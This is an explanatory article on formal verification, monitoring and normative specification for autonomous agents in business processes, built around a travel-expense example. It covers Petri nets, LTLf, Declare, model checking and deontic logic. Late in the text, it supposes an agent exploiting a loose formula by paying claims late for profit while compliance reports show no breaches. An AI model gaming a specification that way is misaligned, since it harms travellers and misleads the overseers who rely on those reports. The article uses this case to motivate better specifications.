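# Formal guarantees for autonomous agents in business processes

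## What would a formal guarantee about an agent in a business process say?

A business process is a set of coordinated activities that people and software carry out to reach an organisational goal, such as buying supplies, settling an insurance claim or reimbursing an employee's travel costs. Business process management (BPM) is the discipline of designing, running and improving such processes. Traditionally, a designer draws the steps and writes a condition for every branch, and software routes each case accordingly. Companies now leave some of the decisions between steps to agents. An agent is a person or program that observes, decides and acts in a process that does not fully determine its choices. Many of the new software agents run on large language models, which usually generate output by a partly random procedure, so two runs on the same claim may end differently.

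A formal guarantee about an agent in a business process is a proved statement that every execution a model allows satisfies a specification, given stated assumptions. People want such guarantees for practical reasons. The research manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) warns that autonomous agents may break compliance rules, disregard social norms or produce bad business outcomes, and that the uncertain behaviour of language models is difficult to test and debug.

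### A travel-expense claim

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes a small process that contains most of the difficulties. A traveller submits the documents for an expense and marks it as customer-facing or internal. A customer-facing claim goes to an expense handler, who assesses the documents. The handler can approve the claim, deny it if the documents are clearly insufficient, or ask for a new submission, which returns the claim to the start. An internal claim skips this assessment and goes to a manager, who approves or denies it. Either decision ends the process.

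A conventional BPM system could run all of this from two attributes, the type of travel and the state of the documents, plus a few rules. De Giacomo and colleagues add the goals of the people involved. The traveller wants approval. The handler wants well-documented claims approved and the others denied or sent back. The manager only wants the claim to reach some decision, because the designers trust the manager to judge on informal knowledge that no rule captures. The process cannot verify the traveller's classification, so a traveller with poor receipts has a reason to call the expense internal.

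A trace is the sequence of events, with their data, that one execution of the process produces. One trace of the expense process is submission with poor documents, customer-facing, assessment, return, submission with good documents, customer-facing, assessment, approval. A specification is a formal description of which traces, or which ways of deciding, are acceptable. The environment is everything that affects the process but that the agents under study do not control. In this example the environment sets the quality of the documents, even though the traveller collects the receipts, so that any guarantee has to hold for both good and poor documents.

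### Assumptions, model, property

Guarantees of this kind share one general form:

> Under assumptions A, every execution of model M satisfies property P.

In the simplest case, the assumptions A, the model M and the property P are all sets of traces, and the guarantee is the inclusion A ∩ M ⊆ P. This means that every trace that both the model and the assumptions allow satisfies the property.

In the expense process, M is the diagram, and P can be the requirement that no claim reaches approval unless the handler has assessed its documents or the manager has received it. P holds because only two arrows in the diagram lead to approval, one from the handler's assessment and one from the manager's desk. It holds even if the three agents are careless or dishonest, provided that the system executes M. P is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation shows in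 a finite part of the trace, in this case at the moment of the improper approval.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every claim eventually reaches a decision. No finite part of a trace can refute it, because the decision might still come. Traces are infinite in the formal version, where a finished process stays in its end state forever. The diagram alone does not guarantee this property, because the handler may send a claim back again and again, and any agent may do nothing, leaving the claim where it is. To prove that every claim reaches a decision, we must assume that each agent eventually acts and that no claim is sent back forever.

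A guarantee can be true and still useless, and each of its three parts can be at fault.

*Assumptions.* Suppose the company proves that every claim reaches a decision, assuming that the handler returns a claim at most twice, and then installs a language-model agent as handler that doesn't count its returns. The proof is still correct, but claims can be returned indefinitely without a decision. Assumptions are also easy to omit. De Giacomo and colleagues consider a traveller who expects the handler to approve good documents and return poor ones, and the manager to deny everything. They write that this traveller can guarantee approval only by the customer-facing route. Their definitions seem to require one more assumption, that the documents are good at some submission, because nothing in the process specification prevents the environment from making them poor every time. The opposite mistake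 is to assume too much. If A contradicts M, no trace satisfies both, so every property holds vacuously.

In the model M, every internal expense goes to the manager, but in the company the routing depends on the label "internal", which nobody checks. A traveller with good receipts can mark a purely internal trip as customer-facing, and the manager never sees the expense. A proof about M doesn't cover this case, because M includes only the label, not whether the trip was actually internal.

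Let the property P be that all three agents reach their goals. If a single controller directs them, P is achievable whatever the state of the documents, and De Giacomo and colleagues describe one plan that achieves it. The controller sends well-documented claims to the handler and all others to the manager, and both approve every claim they receive. The handler meets its goal because it never receives a poorly documented claim. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but under this plan the company approves every claim, which few finance departments would intend.

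### Verify, construct or enforce

One way to obtain a guarantee is to check an existing design, usually by model checking, in which an algorithm examines whether every trace of the model satisfies the property. If a trace does not, the algorithm can normally return it as a counterexample. For the claim "every expense reaches a decision", the counterexample would be the endless loop of returns, and the designer could limit the number of returns to fix it.

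Alternatively, the designer can use synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs the behaviour from the specification. The algorithm either produces a strategy, a function from the history so far to the agent's next action, or shows that no strategy can meet the specification. A strategy produced this way is correct by design, so only the specification itself still needs checking.

A monitor can also enforce a rule while the process runs, without changing the agent. It reads the trace as it grows and reports or blocks violations. De Giacomo and colleagues formalise a version of this that they call guardrailing, in which an algorithm detects when the history no longer fits any strategy the agent may follow and attributes the breach to the agent's last move. To block an improper payment rather than only detect it, the monitor has to sit between the agent and the payment system. Enforcement also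 suits safety better than liveness. A monitor can detect an approval without an assessment, but it can never establish that a decision will not come. In practice a company would replace "eventually" with "within thirty days", which turns the requirement into a safety property.

These routes have different requirements for a language-model agent. Verification needs a model of the agent, but a finance department does not have a faithful model of how a large language model decides. The cautious solution is to let M allow every action at the agent's decision points. The proof then holds whatever the agent does, but it can only establish properties that the surrounding process already guarantees, such as the approval rule above. Proving stronger properties requires either an assumption about the agent or a mechanism that restricts it.

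All of this is different from passing a test suite, which runs a finite number of cases and records the outcomes. Even the expense process has more traces than its seven-event diagram suggests. If we ignore the option of doing nothing and count the documents at each submission only as good or poor, each submission can end the claim in eight ways and send it back in two. A claim with up to ten submissions can then follow 8,184 different traces, and without a limit on returns the number is infinite. A language-model agent can also pass on a trace once and fail on it the next time. Three hundred clean passes on randomly drawn cases rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in a hundred. Calvanese and colleagues also raise the problem of contamination. If a language model has seen the benchmark cases during training, its score overstates how well it will do on new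 ones.

Tests have one advantage over proofs in that they run the real system, with its real database and language model, whereas a proof is about M. A company that relied on the proof alone would never find out about the false labels.

### What is allowed, and how the work is done

In companies, property P can come from an operational specification or a normative frame. An operational specification describes how the work is carried out, usually as a diagram in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation, the standard graphical language for processes) or as a set of constraints in Declare, a language that restricts the order of activities without fixing it completely. A normative frame consists of the obligations, permissions and prohibitions within which an agent may decide freely.

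Calvanese and colleagues use a student assignment to illustrate the difference between normative statements and operational specifications. The rule that an agent must reject any assignment that arrives after the deadline is normative. An operational specification could add that, on rejection, the agent shall retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in the database and send the student an email. The manifesto then offers an alternative to these three instructions, which is to prohibit the agent from deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student. This gives the agent more freedom, for instance to send the email before it writes to the database.

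The two versions are not equivalent, however. Under the prohibition, an agent that never deletes the assignment does not have to inform the student or record anything. Whoever replaces a procedure with a norm has to work out which of the old steps mattered, because a later proof of compliance will cover only the steps that the norm keeps.

The distinction between the operational specification and the normative frame hardly matters if no agent has any choice, since a norm is then one more condition on the process. With autonomous agents, finding a strategy that reaches the objective, as the operational specification requires, is a separate task from choosing one that stays within what the normative frame allows. An expense handler can follow the process diagram exactly and still break a rule against approving a close relative's claims, because the diagram does not contain that rule.

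The boundary is not always clear in real systems. A company may build a norm into its software, for example by letting employees create purchase orders only in a central system that requires approval by two people. Other norms span several cases. A monthly spending limit for a business unit applies to the total of its purchases that month, so a proof about each purchase separately would not show that the unit stays within the limit.

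### From process frames to "principle-based guarantees"

The idea of a frame for autonomous process execution goes back to an earlier manifesto, *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. In it, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues described systems that decide how to run a process within a "process frame", the outermost boundary of what the system may do. They borrowed the word from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who used it for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation. A frame could be tight, like a Petri net (a mathematical model of the steps a process can take), or loose, like a few constraints on the order of events. It could also work through rewards, and the system might revise its own frame as it learned.

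Dumas and colleagues deliberately left the realisation open. This made the concept broad, perhaps too broad to support proofs, because a reward makes some behaviour more likely but rules nothing out. They used "agent" for any person or program entitled to use and control the system, so the agents set the frame and the system worked inside it. In the later manifesto, from 2026, the agents do the work and the frame applies to them.

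The change came in May 2025, at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science meeting centre. *AUTOBIZ*, the report of Dagstuhl Seminar 25192 by De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, includes the notes of a working group on framed autonomy. The group reserved the word "frame" for norms and called the older kind an operational frame. Its example was a retailer whose agents compose order proposals and may add a gift of chocolate or wine. One rule forbids wine for under-age customers, which the group considered easy to write in temporal logic. Another forbids raising an item's price from one proposal to the next, which is harder to verify because it requires reasoning about quantities over time. The group's open questions included how to build language-model agents that can comply with such frames.

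Four workshop papers followed in October 2025. In one of them, *Autonomy in Business Process Execution*, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues stated that BPM lacked formal foundations for framed autonomy. They asked for algorithms that take frames, goals and information about the environment and produce operational specifications that provably comply with the frame and also perform well. They classed both BPMN and Declare as operational. The 2026 manifesto is a little softer on Declare. It acknowledges that Declare's constraints align naturally with norms, although people rarely use them to express obligations or permissions as such.

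Calvanese and colleagues published that manifesto in the journal *Information Systems* in August 2026. It repeats the request for provable compliance, and near the end it advocates research that "advances strong formal foundations that give principle-based guarantees". It doesn't define "principle-based guarantees", but the same sentence lists empirical evaluation with systematic benchmarks as a separate item, which suggests that the phrase doesn't refer to a good benchmark score. The phrase is therefore used here to mean a guarantee that follows from stated principles and a model, not from an observed success rate. The principles are the norms and assumptions that someone has written down and can be asked to defend.

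It is less clear whether companies want this. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, a study with the same main title as the manifesto, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) held semi-structured interviews, some in pairs or groups, with 22 BPM practitioners from various industries about governing agents. Ten of the 22 knew the term "agentic AI", and none had practical experience with it, so their answers are expectations. The sample is also small and comes mostly from selected multinational companies.

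The practitioners asked for clear rules, audit logs and compliance with corporate policy and data protection law. They wanted configurable autonomy, with the agent acting freely in low-risk work such as data preparation and humans overseeing critical decisions. They held several parties responsible for failures, with ultimate responsibility on the organisation that deploys the agent. Nobody in the published results asks for a proof, but some of the demands could be turned fairly directly into properties to prove. One participant told Vu and colleagues that an agent "shouldn't make changes in source systems or install new apps autonomously", which is a safety property that lacks only formal notation. Configurable autonomy is harder to formalise, because someone must first define "low-risk" in terms that the trace contains.

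## How can the permitted order of work be written and checked?

An algorithm can check a guarantee only if the model M and the property P are both written in a formal notation. For the order of work, researchers mostly use Petri nets and temporal logic. A Petri net describes the steps that a process allows at each point, and a trace is acceptable only if the net can produce it. A temporal logic formula sets a condition, and every trace that meets it is acceptable, including ones nobody anticipated. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, therefore call models like Petri nets "closed" and sets of constraints "open".

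### Petri nets and workflow nets

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In a process model, a place usually stands for a stage of the work and a transition for an activity or a decision. Arrows lead to each transition from its input places and from each transition to its output places. In the simplest kind of net, a transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from every input place and adds one to every output place. The complete state of the net is its marking, the number of tokens in each place. When several transitions can fire, the net does not determine which one fires.

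A workflow net is a Petri net with an initial place that no transition puts tokens into and a final place that no transition takes tokens out of. Every other place and transition lies on a path between the two. A case starts as one token in the initial place.

The net for the expense process has six places and nine transitions. A start transition moves the token from the initial place to "ready to submit", and submission moves it to "submitted". The traveller's choice of label then sends it to "with handler" or "with manager". Approval or denial by either person moves it to the final place. The handler can also return the claim, which moves the token back to "ready to submit". The return can't lead to the initial place, so the net needs a separate start transition. Every transition in this net has one input and one output, so there is always exactly one token, and its position shows where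 the claim is.

Tokens are more useful when work runs in parallel. A transition with two output places puts a token in each, so two checks can proceed in any order. A later transition with two input places waits until both have finished.

### Soundness

The usual quality criterion for a workflow net is soundness, which has three parts:

- every case can finish, whatever has happened to it so far;
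- it finishes cleanly, with one token in the final place and none left elsewhere;
- no step is dead, so each transition can fire in at least one execution.

*The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) combines the requirements to finish and to finish cleanly in one condition. Every marking reachable from one token in the initial place must be able to reach the marking with one token in the final place and none elsewhere.

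Unsound nets can be very small. Suppose a company wants a signature before it pays a claim, and its designer draws this:

> handler signs: i → p
> manager signs: i → q
> pay: p and q → f

The single token moves to p or to q, depending on who signs. Payment needs a token in both places, so the claim is stuck after one signature and "pay" is a dead step, meaning it can never fire. The reverse mistake is to send the claim to both people at once and pay on either signature. Every step can then fire, but if the handler's signature triggers the payment, a token remains at the manager's step, and the manager's signature triggers a second payment. In BPMN, both errors come from combining an exclusive gateway, which selects one path, with a parallel gateway, which starts or awaits all of them.

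The formal definition of soundness requires only that the end of a case remains reachable. This is weaker than an older informal version that Blondin and colleagues quote, "For any case, the procedure will terminate eventually". The expense net is sound because a path leads from every place to a decision, but the handler can still return a claim forever. This seldom causes trouble in a conventional process, since staff who want to finish a case will take the path that exists. With autonomous agents, the only path to the end may depend on a decision that one of them has no reason to make.

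To check soundness, one can add a transition from the final place back to the initial place, so that every finished case starts again. The original net is sound exactly when the new one is live and bounded. A net is live if every transition can always fire again later, and bounded if the number of tokens in each place has a fixed limit.

Blondin and colleagues proved that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, settling a question about its exact complexity that had been open for about two decades. In the worst case, any algorithm for the check needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net. Some researchers had already assumed that the check must be very hard because checking liveness and checking boundedness are each very hard. Blondin and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because checking both together can be easier than checking one of them.

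Business processes are usually simpler than the worst case. Checking whether a net is sound and never has more than one token in any place is PSPACE-complete, according to *Polynomial Analysis Algorithms for Free Choice Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (2016). This check needs only polynomial memory, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. For free-choice nets, it takes polynomial time. In these nets, transitions that compete for a token have exactly the same input places, so a choice never depends on what is happening in another part of the net. BPMN diagrams that use only exclusive and parallel gateways translate into free-choice nets, and the faulty payment net above is also free-choice. A designer can therefore check most ordinary diagrams while drawing them.

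All this concerns one case at a time. Blondin and colleagues describe a net in which a single token circles between two places forever, because the last transition needs a token in both. With two tokens, the same net can finish. Another of their nets is sound for one token but can get stuck with two. A proof for a single claim is therefore not enough when several claims share a net and their tokens are indistinguishable. Checking soundness for every number of tokens is PSPACE-complete, which is surprisingly easier than checking it for one token.

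### Temporal logic for traces that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces directly. Computer scientists introduced it for concurrent programs that may run indefinitely, so its traces are infinite. LTLf has the same syntax on finite traces. Its formulas consist of event names, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and two temporal operators, "next" (○) and "until" (U). At position k of a trace:

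- an event name a holds if the event at position k is a;
- ○φ holds if there is a next position and φ holds there;
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from k until then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position. The other common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", or ◇φ, stands for true U φ. "Always φ", or □φ, stands for ¬◇¬φ. The weak until, φ W ψ, stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ, which doesn't require ψ ever to hold.

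Finite traces suit business processes because an expense claim, unlike an operating system, is supposed to end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) showed that this choice changes what some formulas mean. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ holds infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that φ holds at the last event. The "next" operator, ○, is also affected. At the last event of a finite trace, ¬○pay is true and ○¬pay is false, because there is no next event. A modeller who copies formulas from a textbook on infinite traces can therefore get a different rule without noticing.

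LTLf also has a computational advantage. An algorithm can translate every LTLf formula into an ordinary finite automaton, the kind used to match regular expressions. It can then make the automaton deterministic, so that each state has exactly one next state for each event. Infinite traces require more complicated automata. De Giacomo and colleagues nevertheless use infinite traces for the expense process, because the results they need about several agents existed only for LTL. They note that every LTLf formula has an equivalent LTL formula of polynomial size, and expect the finite version would simplify their constructions considerably.

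LTLf cannot express every rule about the order of events. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of requiring a trace to have an even number of events, which a two-state automaton can check. They propose LDLf, a richer logic that adds regular expressions. Its basic reasoning problems are still PSPACE-complete, as they are for LTLf. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2021) replace the regular expressions with automata.

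A more serious limitation for agents is that LTLf describes what happens in a trace, not what could have happened instead. It can express that the handler returns the claim, but not that the handler is able to return it. For the same reason, it cannot express soundness, which concerns what remains possible at each point, or permissions in the strict sense, which need a different kind of logic.

### Declare

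Few process designers want to write temporal formulas. Declare gives them a set of templates with a name, a graphical symbol and a meaning in LTLf, and the designer only fills in the activities. Di Ciccio and Montali trace the core templates back to a catalogue of patterns that engineers used in model checking. Three of them, with activities from an expense department, look like this:

| Constraint | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
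|---|---|---|---|
| response(submit, decide) | □(submit → ◇decide) | submit, assess, decide | decide, submit |
| precedence(approve, pay) | (¬pay) W approve | approve, pay | pay, approve |
| not-coexistence(audit, pay) | ¬(◇audit ∧ ◇pay) | submit, audit | pay, submit, audit |

A response constraint requires the later event once the earlier one has happened, so a decision without a submission satisfies it. Under a precedence constraint, the later event can happen only if the earlier one already has, so an approval without a payment is allowed. Not-coexistence forbids two events from occurring in the same case, in either order. Di Ciccio and Montali's model of a university admission process includes stricter variants, under which pre-enrolment must come immediately after payment of the subscription fee and no rejection may follow an admission.

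A Declare specification is the conjunction of its constraints, and anything that no constraint excludes may happen at any time. An agent can therefore choose its own order of work, but a missing constraint can permit a harmful action. For example, none of the three constraints in the table covers deleting receipts, so an agent may delete them. The expense net does not allow this because it has no transition for deleting receipts.

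### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose payment becomes part of the expense process and the finance department has the rule "no payment before approval". In LTLf this is the precedence constraint (¬pay) W approve. It uses the weak until, W, because the ordinary until would require every trace to contain an approval, so every denied claim would count as a violation.

The automaton for this rule follows from asking what remains of the formula after each event. If the event is an approval, nothing remains to check. After a payment, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Any other event leaves the formula as it was. This gives three states:

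| State | after approve | after pay | after any other event | May the trace end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | released | violated | waiting | yes |
| released | released | released | released | yes |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | no |

The automaton starts in "waiting". In the trace "submit, customer-facing, assess, approve, pay", the first three events leave the automaton in "waiting", the approval moves it to "released", and the payment keeps it there. The trace ends in a permitted state, so it satisfies the rule.

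In the sequence submit, internal, pay, approve, the payment moves the automaton to "violated" at the third event, and the later approval doesn't change that. Because a violation of a safety property is final as soon as it occurs, the same automaton is also useful as a monitor.

The automaton also accepts approve, pay, pay, so the rule as written allows two payments on one approval, which the finance department presumably did not intend. Such a gap is much easier to notice in a table of three states than in the sentence "no payment before approval". Declare has a stricter template, alternate precedence, which requires a new approval between any two payments.

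### Model checking

Model checking tests all the traces of a model against a rule by searching for one that the rule forbids. The algorithm first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden traces. For the payment rule, this is the earlier automaton with "violated" as its only accepting state. The algorithm then runs the model and the automaton side by side and records the pairs of states they reach. If it can reach a pair in which the model has finished and the automaton accepts, the path to that pair is a counterexample. Otherwise, the rule holds in every trace.

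To include payment, the expense net gets one more place, "approved", from which a payment leads to the end. Combined with the three-state automaton, the net can reach eight pairs:

- "waiting" occurs with the initial place, "ready to submit", "submitted", "with handler", "with manager" and, after a denial, the final place;
- "released" occurs with "approved" and, after the payment, with the final place.

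No pair contains "violated", so the rule holds. Eight pairs cover infinitely many traces, because a claim the handler has returned fifty times is in the same state as one returned once.

Suppose someone speeds up internal claims by letting the finance system pay them before the manager decides. The search reaches "violated" after submit, internal, pay. The process ends with a violation whatever the manager decides next, and the designer receives a counterexample such as submit, internal, pay, deny.

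Model checking for LTLf is PSPACE-complete, but De Giacomo and Vardi note that the exponential part of the running time depends only on the formula. Company rules tend to be short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem. Search time is proportional to the number of reachable markings, which grows quickly with parallel work. Twenty parallel checks, each either pending or done, have 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, between the split and the join. Practical tools use compact representations to avoid visiting them one by one, which often helps but doesn't change the worst case.

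### When two sensible rules block each other

Rules can also fail in combination. Suppose the finance department adopts two constraints. The first, response(approve, pay), requires that every approved claim be paid afterwards. The second, not-coexistence(audit, pay), forbids paying a claim that goes to a fraud audit. Both are reasonable, and they are consistent because the trace submit, approve, pay satisfies them.

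An agent submits a claim, the handler approves it, and an auditor opens an audit. Nobody has broken either rule yet, because the payment that is due can still come later and the audited claim has not been paid. But no continuation can satisfy both rules. A payment would break the audit rule, and without a payment the response rule fails when the case ends.

A monitor that runs a separate automaton for each rule misses this conflict because each rule can still be satisfied on its own. An algorithm finds the conflict by combining the automata and marking every combined state from which no acceptable ending is reachable. The audit leads to such a state. In the worst case, combining the automata requires a lot of computation, since twenty constraints with three states each can produce 3²⁰ combined states, about 3.5 billion, although real specifications usually reach far fewer.

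The same analysis shows that the conflict arises because the two constraints together entail a third, not-coexistence(approve, audit), which means that no claim may be both approved and audited. Nobody wrote that rule, and a finance department that knew about it would probably reject it. The department could, for instance, change the response constraint so that an approved claim must be either paid or formally withdrawn.

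An agent, or the software around it, therefore has to check both that the next action breaks no rule and that it leaves some acceptable way to finish. In the Dagstuhl report by De Giacomo and colleagues, Marco Montali presents finite-trace logics and their automata as the basis for framing agents, and includes anticipatory monitoring for frames that agents may break. The automata establish only that an acceptable ending exists. Synthesis is needed to determine whether the agent can reach that ending without the cooperation of others.

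### A formal meaning for BPMN

Companies mostly draw their processes in BPMN, so a proof needs a translation from the diagram to a formal model. The proof applies to the running system only if the execution engine gives the diagram the same meaning. The BPMN standard describes execution by tokens that move along the arrows, much as in a Petri net, but it does so in ordinary prose and for more than 200 elements. Papers disagree about how much this matters. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) maintains that standardisation keeps behaviour consistent across engines. Casciani, Agostinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Formal semantics for knowledge representation and automated reasoning in BPMN process models*, report variability between BPM systems and attribute it to the lack of an agreed formal foundation. *BDafny*, a framework for executing and verifying BPMN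 in the programming language Dafny, is motivated by the same problem. The latter two offer a remedy, so they have some interest in the problem being real, but vendors are unlikely to have all interpreted a prose standard of this size in the same way.

Petri nets are the established target for such translations. *String Diagrams for Process Mining* (2026) describes how Dijkman and colleagues simplified BPMN models in 2008 and encoded them as nets whose reachable markings are the valid token states. This works well for the order of activities, but less well for data and for events that interrupt the whole process, such as a traveller withdrawing a claim while several checks are running. An ordinary transition removes tokens from fixed places, so the net needs a separate cancelling transition for each combination of places where the tokens might be.

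Casciani and colleagues argue that most existing formalisations support reasoning only about control flow, and that data and global exceptions are central to how processes run. They translate BPMN into ConGolog, a logical language for concurrent processes. ConGolog is based on the situation calculus, a logic that describes each action by the preconditions that must hold before it and the effects that hold after it. The action "approve" could have the precondition that the claim is with the handler, and the effect that it is approved. A reasoner can then derive from any history of actions what is true now and which actions are possible next. ConGolog programs combine actions by sequence, choice and concurrency, and an interrupt can suspend lower-priority work when a condition becomes true, which is roughly what a withdrawn claim requires. *SmartPM* (2018) uses IndiGolog, a descendant of ConGolog,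 whose interpreter searches for a legal, terminating execution while the agent continues to observe its environment.

Casciani and colleagues claim a rigorous treatment of global exceptions as their main novelty. Their framework analyses a BPMN model before execution and predicts run-time errors in a safe simulation. They built a prototype and report that the translation is computationally feasible and that the reasoning tasks give semantically correct results.

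They also present the framework as a foundation for reasoning layers in AI-augmented BPM systems. A language-model agent about to deny a claim, for example, could first submit the action to the reasoner, which would derive from the process model whether the action is possible and whether a later step would then fail. The agent would not have to rely on its own prediction of what the process does. However, the answer would be only as good as the preconditions and effects written into the model, and the reasoner would not make the agent submit its actions for checking. Reasoning about unrestricted data in the richer language is also undecidable in general, so guarantees depend on limiting what the rules may mention.

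### What these models leave out

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish automation, the execution of predefined tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which agents choose how to act within a frame. Declare allows some autonomy, since the people who carry out the process may vary it within the constraints. But the basic forms of Declare and workflow nets do not record who makes a choice. In the expense net, "approve" and "return" are two transitions that compete for the same token, and the net would be the same if the traveller made that choice instead of the handler. A designer can write the name of a role beside each transition, but the definition of soundness does not use it.

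The models also leave out the purpose of the choices. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that process models reduce goals to designated final states, such as the end events of a BPMN diagram. The expense net has one final place, and approved and denied claims both reach it properly, although the traveller wants only approval.

Both omissions affect what the algorithms can prove. Soundness treats all choices as favourable, since a case counts as able to finish if some sequence of choices finishes it. An LTLf rule has to hold whatever anyone does, so model checking treats all choices as unfavourable. Checking whether good receipts are enough for a traveller to obtain approval requires treating the traveller's choices as favourable and those of the handler, the manager and the environment as unfavourable. This is possible only if the model records who makes each choice.

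## How can obligations, permissions and breaches be expressed?

Suppose a company's travel policy requires it to pay every approved claim within 30 days, and one claim is still unpaid on day 31. The company is in breach of the policy, which still applies. It still owes the money and perhaps something extra for the delay. The missed deadline means that a process diagram showing payment within 30 days is wrong about this claim, but it doesn't make the policy false.

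Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, explains the difference in terms of consistency. A trace in which someone pays an unapproved claim contradicts the statement "nobody ever pays an unapproved claim". But the same trace is consistent with "nobody may pay an unapproved claim", and together they describe a breach. The automaton for "no payment before approval" has a state for violations, but no event leads out of that state, and nothing in the automaton represents what anyone must do next.

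*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) uses a distinction Marek Sergot drew in 1990 between qualification norms, which define legal properties and relationships, and norms of conduct, which define how an ideal agent would behave. Only norms of conduct can be breached. In a policy, "A trip counts as customer-facing if the traveller meets a customer" is a qualification norm, and "Travellers must label their trips truthfully" is a norm of conduct.

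### The deontic operators

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(pay) means that payment is obligatory. An action α is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, written O¬α. It is permitted, written Pα, if it is not forbidden, so Pα is short for ¬O¬α.

Standard deontic logic, the simplest common version, gives these operators a meaning through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, the logic designates some worlds as ideal, meaning that everyone in them does what they ought to do. Then:

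- α is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world;
- α is permitted if it holds in at least one ideal world;
- α is forbidden if it holds in none.

The actual world need not be ideal, so O(pay) can be true even if nobody pays. Most deontic logics also assume that whatever is obligatory is permitted, Oα → Pα. This prevents an action from being both obligatory and forbidden, and it requires every world to have at least one ideal world.

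Under these definitions, an action is permitted if nothing forbids it. Logicians call this weak permission. A strong permission is a norm that explicitly allows something. If a policy forbids business class but adds that travellers may book it on flights over eight hours, the addition is a strong permission that creates an exception to the prohibition. Other norms can depend on it, such as a rule that anyone who may fly business class may also claim airport lounge costs.

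If weak permission is enough, an autonomous agent may do anything that the policy does not forbid, as in Declare. A cautious company could instead require strong permission for risky actions, such as changing the bank account on a claim. The agent would then stop if the policy did not explicitly permit such an action.

### When payment is late

Suppose the policy also says that if the company does not pay within 30 days, it owes the traveller interest. Logicians call the duty to pay interest a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has breached another obligation.

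An obvious way to write the policy in LTLf, the temporal logic for finite traces, is "paid in time or interest paid". LTLf has no clock, so let "day 30" be an event that the system records when the thirtieth day after approval ends. The formula is then

> ((¬day30) U pay) ∨ ◇interest

Four traces show what it accepts:

| After approval | Formula | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| pay, day 30 | satisfied | no breach |
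| day 30, pay, interest | satisfied | breach, with interest paid |
| day 30, interest | satisfied | breach, claim still unpaid |
| day 30, pay | violated | breach, interest still owed |

The formula has the same truth value in three situations that a finance department has to distinguish. It is even true of a trace in which the traveller receives the interest but never the money claimed. *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, calls an obligation perdurant if it remains active after its breach. The duty to pay the claim is presumably perdurant.

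The formula doesn't count late payment as a breach, so an agent that computes its strategy from it has no reason to avoid paying late. If the company earns more by holding the cash for another month than it pays in interest, the agent does better by paying late, and a compliance report based on the formula would show no breaches.

Standard deontic logic records the breach but has trouble with its consequences. Let t mean that the company pays on time and i that it pays interest. The policy and the facts are:

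1. O(t): the company ought to pay on time.
2. O(t → ¬i): it ought to be that, if the company pays on time, it pays no interest.
3. ¬t → O(i): if the company does not pay on time, it ought to pay interest.
4. ¬t: the company does not pay on time.

The first two statements imply that the company pays on time in every ideal world and therefore pays no interest there, which gives O(¬i). The other two give O(i). Paying interest is then both obligatory and forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Yet the four statements are consistent in English, and an accounts department could follow them.

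This is a version of a paradox published in 1963 by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose example was a man who ought to go to help his neighbours but doesn't. Rewriting the third statement as O(¬t → i) removes the contradiction, but that formula follows from O(t) alone, because no ideal world contains a late payment. For the same reason, O(¬t → x) holds for any x, including firing the accountant. Ideal worlds contain no breaches, so they cannot determine what someone should do after one. The temporal formula avoids the contradiction only because, under it, late payment is no longer wrong.

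### Rules with exceptions and compensation

Governatori and his co-authors use defeasible deontic logic for process compliance. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion, which can be an obligation or a permission, unless there is a stronger reason against it. When two applicable rules conflict, a priority relation determines which one prevails. If there is no priority between them, neither conclusion follows.

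The connective ⊗ links an obligation to whatever compensates for its breach. The expression O(a) ⊗ O(b) means that a is obligatory and that b becomes obligatory if someone violates the first obligation. Chains can be longer, for example by requiring a report to the auditors if the company doesn't pay the interest either. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo presented an operator of this kind in 2006.

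Suppose the travel policy also says that the company need not pay within 30 days while a claim is under dispute. Its rules are:

> r1: approved ⇒ O(pay by day 30) ⊗ O(pay interest)
> r2: disputed ⇒ P(not pay by day 30)
> r2 has priority over r1

Take an approved claim that nobody disputes and that the company has not paid by day 30. The derivation has four steps:

1. The claim is approved, so r1 applies.
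2. Nothing establishes a dispute, so r2 does not apply and no rule opposes r1. Payment by day 30 is obligatory.
3. The company has not paid by day 30, so it has breached that obligation.
4. The breach activates the next part of the chain, and the company must pay interest.

If we add the fact that the claim is disputed, both rules apply and conflict, and r2 wins. The company is then permitted not to pay by day 30, and the obligation to pay by that day can no longer be derived. Late payment is therefore not a breach, so the chain never reaches the interest. The new fact has removed two conclusions, whereas in classical logic adding premises never invalidates a proof.

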